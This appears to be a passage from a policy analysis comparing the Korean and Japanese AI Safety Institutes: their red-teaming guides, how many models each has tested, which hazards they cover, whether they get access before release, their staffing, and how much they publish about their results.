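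The choice of subjects suggests that each institute could fill a gap in the other's work. J-AISI's guide to red-teaming has a detailed example only for text. Korea AISI has more testing experience than J-AISI but has published much less about its methods. 春夏冬 observed that the Japanese announcement gave no details of the Korean presentation and mentioned no signed agreement or plan for joint work. The stated aim was to prepare for regular exchanges. South Korea's joint test with Singapore went much further, producing shared tasks, two sets of results and a public report.

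### The gap between the name and the work

The two institutes look quite different when one asks the same five questions of both.

| | Korea AISI | J-AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | 42 Korean and foreign models by April 2026 | four named models, apart from the network's joint exercises |
| Which hazards? | hacking, biological weapons, weak safeguards, agents' behaviour and data leaks | attack code, with benchmarks for eight areas in preparation |
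| What access? | no model before its public release, as of August 2026 | no sign of any before release |
| How many testers? | six | no published number |
| What does it publish? | results for Kanana and for three models without names | scores for named models, with the method, and guides and tools for companies |

Korea AISI's name fits its evaluation work well, since *anjeon* in its broad sense covers weapons and hacking as well as data leaks by careless agents. The Korean tests cover a wider range than anything J-AISI has published about models it tested itself.

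The word *anjeon* ("safety") in the Korean institute's name suggests an authority that checks things on people's behalf, but people cannot use a check if they never learn the result. The list of 42 models shows that testing took place, but not whether it was thorough or led any company to fix a fault. J-AISI had little testing of its own to report until October 2026, but outsiders can now judge the quality of its work on four models better than that of Korea AISI's work on 42.

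Korea AISI could also narrow the gap between what it tests and what it publishes without hiring anyone. It already has scores for released models, and could publish them if the ministry allowed it and the institute stopped letting companies refuse. J-AISI would need longer to narrow its own gap, because Japan still has to hire evaluators and build a test facility before J-AISI can test as widely as its definition of safety implies.
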